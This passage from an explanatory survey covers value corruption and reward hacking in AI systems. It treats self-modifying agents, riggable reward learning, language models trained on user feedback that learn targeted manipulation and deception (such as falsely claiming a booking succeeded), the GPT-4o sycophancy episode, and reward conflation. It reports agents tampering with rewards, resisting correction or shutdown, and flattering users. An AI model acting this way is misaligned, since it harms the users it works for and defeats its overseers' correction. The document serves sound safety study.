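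For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to set its utility function to a constant 1, whether or not it foresees how the change will affect its later moves. The agent then expects a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better because utility never exceeds 1. Once the chess agent has sent the command, it values its future at 10, although that future is worth only 1 by the original function. This is value corruption, and more experience cannot correct it because the new function returns 1 whatever happens. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving utility and becomes hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which outcome to expect.

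An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it predicts its future as though its current policy will keep choosing its actions. The theorem shows that the agent assigns the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world but modify the agent differently. The agent has no incentive to corrupt itself but may do so by accident, as a Mars rover might damage its computer by driving into a rock. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment will typically build an ignorant one.

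A realistic agent makes only harmless changes. If its initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic value, then every policy π_t that it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function:

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here h is the history so far, and Q₁ is the long-run value of an action, as measured by the original function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. Keeping π₁ would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other, so the successor has a lower expected value and an optimal agent rejects it. The same argument applies at every later step.

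The theorem still allows useful edits, such as a faster program that makes the same choices, and designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. The theorem also improves on an earlier result by Hibbard, who showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, since a successor may have bad plans for situations that never arise.

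### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Under the theorems, whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it values the future, whereas Omohundro presented goal preservation as a consequence of rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality alone does not require an agent to keep its goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she won't finish the wall, but by then she will no longer have the goal. In their view she has not been irrational, because she never fails at a goal she still has.

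In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and is giving up a necessary means to it. This reply assumes that she values the future as a realistic agent does. Another commenter thought the paper was describing hedonistic agents. Southan disagreed, saying the paper claims only that agents would not be irrational if they changed their goals, and does not predict that they will. He accepted that there could be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals.

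Someone who wants to predict an AI system's behaviour can ask which kind of valuation its designers or training gave it, without settling the question of rationality. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards preserving them. This is a weaker claim than saying that nearly all agents will preserve their desires.

### Where a realistic agent still goes wrong

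A realistic agent can behave only as well as its original utility function allows. The chess agent's function was the reward it received, so the theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its input by hacking the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move. Omohundro describes a similar weakness in a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its register of games won. He recommends defining the goal as what should happen in the world.

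A realistic agent may also have a reason to stop learning. Suppose its designers want its utility function to improve as it learns what people value. The agent judges the future by its present function, so it expects later versions to pursue the wrong things and may switch the learning off.

Exploration creates a similar problem. An agent usually loses a little expected utility when it tries an unpromising action, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. The edit is locally justified, but the agent may then never discover that an estimate was too low, like the robot that stayed away from the storeroom.

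### When choices are only nearly optimal

The proof for realistic agents assumes that the agent rejects any successor that is even slightly worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when it doesn't. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice comes within ε of the highest achievable long-run value. They then consider the policy that the agent has at a later step t, and measure how much long-run value it loses from that step onwards compared with the original policy. If the agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, its expected loss is at most

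min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The table gives the result for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The highest possible long-run value is 10, so a loss of 10 means the agent has lost all of that value.

| Step | Largest possible expected loss, as seen from that step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | about 0.1 |
| 45 | about 1 |
| 67 | 10 |

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The agent tolerates this as long as γ^(t−1)δ is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The other limit, 1/(1 − γ), is the most value the agent can lose.

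Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the bound. Suppose working earns a reward of 1 per step and idling earns 0. Policy 1 works for one step and hands over to policy 2, which works for one step and hands over to policy 3, and so on. From policy 67 onwards, every policy idles. Measured from step 1, the idling loses 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, of discounted reward, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. Measured from step 2, the loss is about 0.0106, which exceeds the tolerance, but policy 2 is now in control and nothing requires it to stay within the tolerance. The loss grows by about 11% with each successor until the agent stops working.

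This doesn't happen if every policy along the way stays within 0.01 of optimal, because the loss at each step is then at most 0.01. Policy 1 meets that standard in every situation. If someone restored it at step 60, the agent would work for another 66 steps. If an agent could not modify itself, a decision rule this good in every situation would guarantee that it stayed within 0.01 of optimal. When the agent can modify itself, the guarantee covers only its first policy.

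Making the first policy more accurate delays the problem only a little. If ε is ten times smaller, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 89 instead of step 67. A higher discount factor helps more, because distant losses are then discounted less. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the ceiling rises to 100 and the bound doesn't reach it until step 918.

The bound applies to the expected loss, so an unlucky agent can lose almost everything much sooner. Suppose a particular first observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. The agent could adopt a successor that does nothing useful after that observation but otherwise works perfectly. It would lose 9 in the rare case, but its expected loss would be only 0.009, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 might accept this successor.

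### A wrong goal, followed consistently

Errors in the utility function don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice by its own utility function, but this function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. Tětek and colleagues prove that its loss by the correct function is at most

2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2

at every step. The utility function can misjudge a policy's long-run value by up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If it overrates a bad policy by 0.1 and underrates the best one by 0.1, the agent may choose the bad policy and lose 0.2. For example, suppose careful work is worth 1 per step and careless work 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. It may then work carelessly forever, losing 0.02 at each step.

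The two values of ε measure an error in utility per step and a shortfall in long-run value, respectively. With these numbers, the agent with the wrong utility function can lose 20 times as much as the imperfect optimiser at the start, but the bound on the imperfect optimiser's loss overtakes it at step 30. The agent with the wrong function judges every successor by that same slightly wrong function, so its loss does not grow. For the same reason, it would resist attempts to correct the function.

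The same holds for wrong beliefs about the world. If an agent's predictions of its next observation are off by up to 1 percentage point, the bound is about 1.65 at every step. A discount factor that is too low also causes a loss that does not grow over time. When an agent has several of these faults at once, the bounds add up, but only the part due to imperfect choice grows.

### How far the result reaches

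These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will perform this badly. The chain of 67 policies arises only if the agent's mistakes fall in an unfortunate order. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that loss would grow similarly under a range of realistic models of imperfect choice. An agent that usually made tiny errors and occasionally a large one would need a different analysis.

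How much the loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the designers care less about later steps, the loss is only 0.01 when valued at the start. It becomes a serious problem if they care about the distant future but discount it because planning that far ahead takes too much computation.

Tětek and colleagues also assume that an agent can make any change to itself at any step. Most systems can't, though Tětek and colleagues suggest that an agent in a complex environment might get close over a long time by combining smaller changes. And they assume that no one corrects the agent. In the working and idling example, an operator could prevent the entire loss by restoring the first policy every 50 steps. The operator would need a copy of that policy and an agent that allows it to be reinstalled. Tětek and colleagues see their result as another reason to study how to build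 agents that accept correction.

Both papers assume that self-modification has no direct effect on the world, much like the privacy assumption in the gridworld. Omohundro's vengeful agent violates this assumption. Hudson gives a test for whether an agent's present goal encourages such a change. The test uses the present goal to value a future in which the agent has changed its goal, then caps that value at what the same future would be worth if the agent had kept its goal. If the cap alters which actions are best, the present goal encourages tampering. Suppose that, measured by its old goal, the agent can get 6 by keeping that goal and 8 by adopting a vengeful one. The cap lowers the 8 to 6 and removes the advantage of changing, which shows that the old goal encouraged the agent to replace it.

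### Testing every successor

An outside check can require later policies, as well as the first, to meet a standard. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose such a check in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. It is based on Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its own program only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead. They compare a proposed version with the current one on fresh test cases and adopt the new version only if it scores significantly better.

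Repeated testing would eventually let a bad change through by chance if every test had the same error rate. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget δ and allow the kth test an error probability of at most

δ/[k(k + 1)]

With δ = 0.05, this is 0.025 for the first test, about 0.008 for the second and about 0.0005 for the tenth. The sum never exceeds 0.05, however many tests there are, so the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. Failed attempts also count toward this limit. In the working and idling example, policy 2 earns the same as policy 1, so the check would give no grounds for adopting it, and the chain would stop there.

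In one simulation, Wu and colleagues also tried adopting any change that looked better in a screening of eight paired comparisons. At least one useless or harmful change got through in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Stricter testing takes far more data. By their formula, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of approving a true improvement of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the first test, and about 5,000 are enough at the hundredth. An improvement of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

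The guarantee assumes that the measure of success stays the same and that the agent cannot edit the tests, the test data or the record of the error budget. A later section covers systems that can edit their own tests. A certificate also covers only the score on the chosen tests, not every consequence of the change. Wu and colleagues point out that SEA, a July 2026 framework that builds on their method, does not prove that the whole system stays safe when each accepted change alters the data for later tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that a constraint designers have verified for one version of an evaluator may fail after the system revises that evaluator. The survey calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision.

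Other researchers are looking for conditions under which an agent has good reason to trust its successors. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski calls this the search for "tiling" results and describes self-trust as the main obstacle to avoiding harmful changes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports a proof by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that one kind of idealised agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system does. Demski's current project, described in his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, drops this requirement. It models human and AI progress as two reasoners with limited powers and studies when one should trust the other.

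A change that improves an agent's performance can still damage its ability to learn. A curve flexible enough to pass through any ten points can fit ten data points perfectly and still be useless for predicting the eleventh. An agent that keeps making its model more flexible to fit its past experience may have the same problem. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds that general guarantees of learning hold only if there is a limit on the flexibility of all the models that the agent's edits could reach. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human oversight. Corrections from people are also data, so an agent that has passed the limit may fail to apply a correction to new cases.

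## Systems that change the people whose feedback they learn from

An agent that learns its goal from people can change that goal by changing what the people say, without modifying its own code. In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, the user asked for diamonds whatever the agent did, but a chatbot can flatter, mislead or persuade its users and then learn from the ratings they give.

A system can raise its ratings by flattering people or by changing them. A chatbot that praises every poem exploits its users' existing liking for praise. If users who once wanted criticism come to want only praise, the chatbot has changed their taste. Users who are only flattered keep the standards they need to spot the problem later, but users whose taste has changed may not.

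### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. In the running example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends and can ask either the mother or the father. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1.

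If the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most reward by asking the mother. Her answer teaches the child nothing new, so the child is effectively choosing its goal when it chooses whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy affects the reward function the agent expects, on average, to end up with.

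A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so that asking reveals the goal without determining it. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's full history of actions and observations, and μ is a possible environment. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but they cannot change P(R | μ).

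| What the child believes | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | No | No |
| Each parent independently says either career with equal probability | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot change that chance by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the choice still determines the child's goal.

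An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

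A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose a child will become a banker if it asks its mother which career to choose and a doctor if it asks its father, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Under the banker's reward function, asking the father is worth 10 and asking the mother 9. Under the doctor's, they are worth 1 and 0. Asking the father is better under both. But the child scores each option by the reward function it will end up with, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

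Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. For any riggable process, some way of assigning reward functions to the same answers would make the best policy do so. They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker form of the converse holds too. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and so the same best policy. This equivalence does not make the manipulation harmless, since the chess agent still plays to lose.

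In a gridworld version, each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and an agent that has asked nobody gives each career a weight of one half. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. It went directly to the banker's money and valued this at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although the true value was −0.1. A counterfactual learner of the kind described earlier, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said, fetched the doctor's stethoscope and received a reward of 0.9.

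That remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable.

### When the person's preferences change

The parents in this example never change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people who do. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule

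T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of both the next situation and the person's next cognitive state. One person's successive reward functions may favour different policies, and nothing in the mathematics settles which should count.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. Doing nothing counts as 0 and lets him return to his original views. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps, the ratings he gives at each step add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The original Bob would have rated the same ten steps at −1,000 in total, and the converted Bob at +1,000.

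A learner that predicted 800 would be right about the ratings. If the intended reward is what the original Bob wanted, that estimate is 1,800 too high, and the system's own actions caused the error. If the intended reward is what Bob wants at each moment, the estimate is correct. Carroll and colleagues add that the influence can look welcome in a different story with the same numbers, such as one where Bob is a boy who hates piano practice until a teacher talks him into it.

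They compare eight standards for judging such a system and find a weakness in each.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even with one step left |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, including bad ones |
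| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick forms of influence, and limits what the system can do |
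| Privileged | One "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | One dissenting set can rule out everything except inaction |

Judging by initial preferences can give a system a reason to change them, even though it seems to remove any such reason. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then dislikes the life, valuing it at −10 per step. The natural-shifts standard gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

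Limiting how far ahead the system plans prevents only some kinds of influence. Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step onward, so a system that plans one or two steps ahead has no reason to do it. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead uses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time standard. They liken the usual way of training chatbots, which has people compare replies, to the final standard, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

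### Language models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would find such opportunities. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

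| Setting | What the model learned to do | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Encourage drug use, violence or theft that the user already wanted to engage in | Flatters an existing wish |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Flatters an existing opinion |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more undecided users go ahead | Changes a decision |
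| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | Deceives the user or changes a plan |

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy runs with a mixed population. Users whose background notes implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, and users whose notes implied independence did not. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It still told the groups apart when the notes did not mention gullibility. The model had learned to find users who were already vulnerable.

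Such targeting is hard to detect from outside. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

Two safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into the training set, making up as much as 75% of it. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

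Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The main limitation is that no real people took part. In the advice setting, the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Most of the evidence comes from conversations with one or two replies. Training over ten steps was too unstable to show much, so the experiments reveal little about slow changes in what people want.

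### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known commercial case, the feedback came from real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

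The checks before release had part of the same flaw. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups is likely to do well when thumbs-ups are part of the test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

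The episode is evidence of flattery. The update appealed to users' liking for agreement, and OpenAI did not report whether a few days of it changed what they wanted. Its planned remedies included testing for sycophancy, being able to block a release over the model's behaviour, and giving much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That last measure could reduce quick flattery but increase the incentive to change people, according to Carroll and colleagues' argument. They prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that optimises real-time ratings over a long enough period will cause a one-way change in a person if that change allows higher average ratings than any policy can earn without it.

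### Evidence that people change

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured such changes. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, through simulated emotion and signs of personal interest, and others cold and formal.

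In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Users rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the weeks. These users were enjoying the model less while becoming more attached to it. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would overestimate how much people would like the model after a month.

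Repeated contact with a system can change how people use it more than personalisation does. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice on five consecutive days. Several of the changes in how they interacted with the models came from repeated exposure rather than personalisation, although personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

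Users may also reward a system that changes them for the worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. They still rated that model higher for quality and trust than a less agreeable one, and said they were more likely to use it again. The experiment shows a change in people's intentions, which may or may not reflect a lasting change in their values.

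Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They rated each conversation for its potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand received it.

They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Users gave thumbs-ups more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on the assistant's words or judgements in ways that distorted their own, probably because many of them expressed regret. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

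Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that is trained on human judgements and scores replies during training. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, they generated up to 32 replies and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it.

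None of these studies retrained a model on feedback from people it had already changed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, the experimenters set the model's style themselves.

### When tastes and models shift together

Developers are working on faster ways for models to learn from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model directly on its conversations. In tests with simulated users, the updated model fit a user's preferences better than the original did more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Such a method follows a change in preferences whether or not the model caused it.

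*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full loop mathematically. In each round, a model produces several candidates, users pick the one they like best, and the developers train the next model on the picks. Users' tastes then shift partway toward the new model's output. The analysis extends performative prediction to the preferences of the people who choose the training data.

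Suppose a model produces 70% jokes and 30% essays, while users slightly prefer essays and pick them 55% of the time when offered one of each. With fixed tastes, essays would gradually take over. Now let tastes move halfway toward the model's current mix after each round. In Wei and colleagues' equations, with two candidates per choice and users who would pick jokes 88% of the time if they had come to like only jokes, the share of jokes develops as follows:

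| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 70% | 68% | 71% | 76% | 83% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The picks favour essays in the first round, but seeing mostly jokes then shifts users' tastes toward jokes. The users end up satisfied with a product they would not have chosen at the start. Wei and colleagues prove that any type of output can become locked in this way if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes and its features differ from those of every other type.

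Adding fixed reference data to each training set can prevent lock-in. If half of every training set in the example came from an archive with equal numbers of jokes and essays, the mix would settle at 50% jokes from any starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to a single outcome, but their bounds are very cautious. With the numbers used here, the bounds would guarantee a single outcome only if users' picks made up less than about one in 6,000 training items. The archive's contents also affect the outcome, so its curators take over part of the choice from the users.

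### Telling help from manipulation

One objection is that all advice changes people. A teacher who never changed a pupil's interests would be a poor teacher, and Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Sharma and colleagues do not count every change in behaviour as harmful either. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill but can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

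Bob's conversion could count as "value corruption" for the writers mentioned earlier who use the term only for damage to human values, even if the system predicted his ratings perfectly. These writers disagree about what the damage is. If people can be mistaken about their true values, they can lose something important while approving of every step. If there are no such true values, a change may be bad only when it goes against people's own preferences about how their values should develop.

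Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability compares a policy π with a policy of doing nothing, π₀. The system may influence a person only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state θ. The converted Bob cannot outvote the original one, but the boy who hates piano practice can veto his lessons too. The test also requires designers to say what "doing nothing" would mean, which is difficult for a system that people already use every day.

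*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on influence instead of a veto. It measures how far a person's preferences have moved from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If D_t is that distance at time t, the system must keep

D_t ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ D_t ≤ B

where B is the total budget for influence. This leaves room for gradual learning. But the limits apply to the size and speed of a change, whatever its direction. An accurate warning that immediately puts someone off smoking could break the limit, while a slow series of small falsehoods stays within it.

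Sharma and colleagues define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less consistent with their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant could disempower them by misleading them about which species live there, pressuring them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or writing a public comment that misstates their position.

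An inauthentic judgement is hard to recognise from outside. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements in their main sample, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. Asking people whether they regret a change has a similar weakness. Most users who had acted on false beliefs validated by the assistant still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

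## When a means comes to be pursued as an end

A system that learns from people's choices can misread what they want even if it never changes them, because people often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when the person would rather have a healthier kind of ice cream.

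Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce the more general question of how much harm such a confusion can do. They study a reward function that is correct except that it gives each state a little credit for its long-run value. In a world with only three states, this small error is enough to produce the worst possible behaviour.

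### A robot that never delivers its parcel

The three states could describe a delivery robot. It waits at a depot, where a parcel arrives with probability ε at each step. Once it has a parcel, it drives and receives a reward of −1 per step. At each step it can keep driving or deliver the parcel. A delivery gives a reward of M and returns the robot to the depot.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An average round then takes 17 steps: 15 waiting, one driving and one delivering. The robot earns −1 + 20 = 19 per round, or 1.12 per step. A robot that drives around forever with its first parcel earns −1 per step, and no policy can do worse.

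This model ranks policies by their average reward per step, without discounting, and the value V of a state is how much more the robot will earn in total if it starts there instead of at the depot. A robot with a parcel has saved an average of 15 steps of waiting, each worth 1.12, so driving has a value of 16.8. The last column of the table shows a learned reward that is 85% true reward and 15% value.

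| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving with a parcel | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Delivering | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Delivering still has by far the highest learned reward, but the robot can collect it only about once every 17 steps. A full round now earns 1.7 + 19.8 = 21.5, or 1.26 per step, while driving earns 1.7 at every step. The robot therefore earns the most learned reward by never delivering the parcel.

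Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive number c and some constant k, which only rescale r̂ and do not affect which policy is best. With the numbers above, the robot stops delivering once β exceeds about 13%. If a delivery paid 1,000 and a parcel arrived once in 1,000 steps, about 0.2% would be enough.

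The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. Suppose r̂ conflates reward and value to at least some fixed degree β*, whatever M and ε are. Then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the average of r̂ has a true average reward of −1. Their proof shows that ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*² are sufficient. For a conflation of 10%, this means that parcels arrive less than once in 30 steps and the payment is above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since in the case above a conflation of 13% was enough with a payment of only 20.

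The theorem covers only this small world, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent cannot return often to high-reward states and can remain in a high-value state whose reward is well below average.

The learning method put the error into the reward function before the robot acted. The robot's own actions did not cause it, so this is not value corruption as defined here. It is still reward hacking, because switching from delivering to driving raises the average observed reward from 1.26 to 1.7 and lowers the average intended reward from 1.12 to −1.

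### Why human feedback produces the mixture

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and usually choose the clip with the higher total. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example in which this assumption fails. A robot in a grid earns reward only when it reaches a treasure in the corner. Most people would prefer a clip in which the robot moves toward the treasure to one in which it moves away, even if it doesn't reach the treasure in either. If they counted only the reward in each clip, they would have no preference.

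A more realistic model adds the value of the state in which the clip ends:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Suppose people score clips this way, and each clip shows a single step. In one pair, both clips start at the depot, but the delivery robot gets a parcel and starts driving in the first and keeps waiting in the second. People prefer the first, although driving has a reward of -1 and waiting has a reward of 0. A method that models preferences using only the reward within each clip can fit this choice only by assigning driving a higher reward than waiting.

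Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals V plus a constant when there are unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states. Driving then yields 16.8 per step, compared with 2.1 for a normal round. The robot drives forever even if the reward for a delivery is only 1.1, barely more than the penalty for the trip. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value from them. Marklund and colleagues do not calculate how much value the mixture would contain in practice.

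Their best empirical example comes from Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments, in which agents played Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded the climb, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Designers can make the same mistake when they write a reward function by hand. The boat in *CoastRunners* earned points for hitting targets along the course, which were meant to help it finish the race.

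Two hypothetical cases suggest more serious consequences. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who might begin by resisting the urge to wash their hands for one minute and work up to longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, and cured patients leave, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise. In the second, a person wants an agent to shut itself down. The agent gets credit for steps toward shutdown, so it stays on to keep repeating them. Omohundro's agents would resist shutdown because they need to survive to achieve their goals, but this agent stays on even though it was given shutdown as its goal.

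Marklund and colleagues caution that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. The effect of treating feedback as reward also depends on what the feedback expresses. If people judge how good an action is compared with the best one available, a method that treats these judgements as rewards still leads to the best policy. In the example, delivering would score 0 and driving on would score −2.1. But in earlier research, agents that used learned approximations of such scores performed poorly.

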